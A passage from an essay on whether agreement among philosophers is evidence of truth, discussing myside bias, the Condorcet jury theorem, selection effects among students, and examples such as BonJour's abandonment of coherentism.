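Smith argues that if philosophers did come to agree, their agreement would not give us even an initial reason to think they were right. Condorcet's result about majorities holds only if the judges do better than chance on average, and she sees no good reason to think philosophers do. They are prone to myside bias, which resembles confirmation bias but comes from a wish to defend one's existing beliefs.

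In a 1979 experiment, people read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Supporters of the death penalty found the first study more convincing, and opponents found the second more convincing. More intelligent people are no less prone to this bias, and some evidence suggests that they are better at defending what they already thought. A philosopher with strong opinions will therefore tend to keep them, whether or not they were right to begin with.

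Smith expects the bias to be strongest on questions about which people have convictions before they study philosophy. Many students arrive with firm opinions about abortion or the death penalty, but few have any about the rules of modal logic. If she is right, indirect feedback has the least influence on the subjects where moral philosophers' judgments would be most useful.

Agreement can also grow because students who don't share the usual intuitions leave philosophy. If 60 percent of students share an intuition and half of the others leave, 75 percent of those who remain will share it. Chalmers makes a related point about God. He sees major convergence towards atheism, but theists will call that a step backwards, and we can't prove them wrong from the numbers alone.

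A defender of philosophy might say that Smith goes too far, and I think this is partly right. Agreement would be completely uninformative only if philosophers were exactly as likely to do worse than chance as better. It also matters how they came to agree. Myside bias inclines people to keep their old opinions, so it cannot explain why a philosopher abandons a view after defending it for years, as Laurence BonJour did with the coherence theory of justification. If many philosophers from rival schools changed their minds in the same direction for different reasons, that would be much better evidence than a large majority that had existed from the start. Smith accepts that such conversions happen but thinks they are rare, and the small shifts between the two surveys support her.

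The best candidate in ethics is probably the belief that all people are equal. Chalmers counts it among the few moral and political questions on which philosophers may have reached consensus, and many earlier philosophers grew up believing the opposite. But he adds that this agreement reflects a change in wider society. Philosophers may have learned from the same campaigns and reforms as everybody else, in which case the change is little evidence that their training improved their intuitions.
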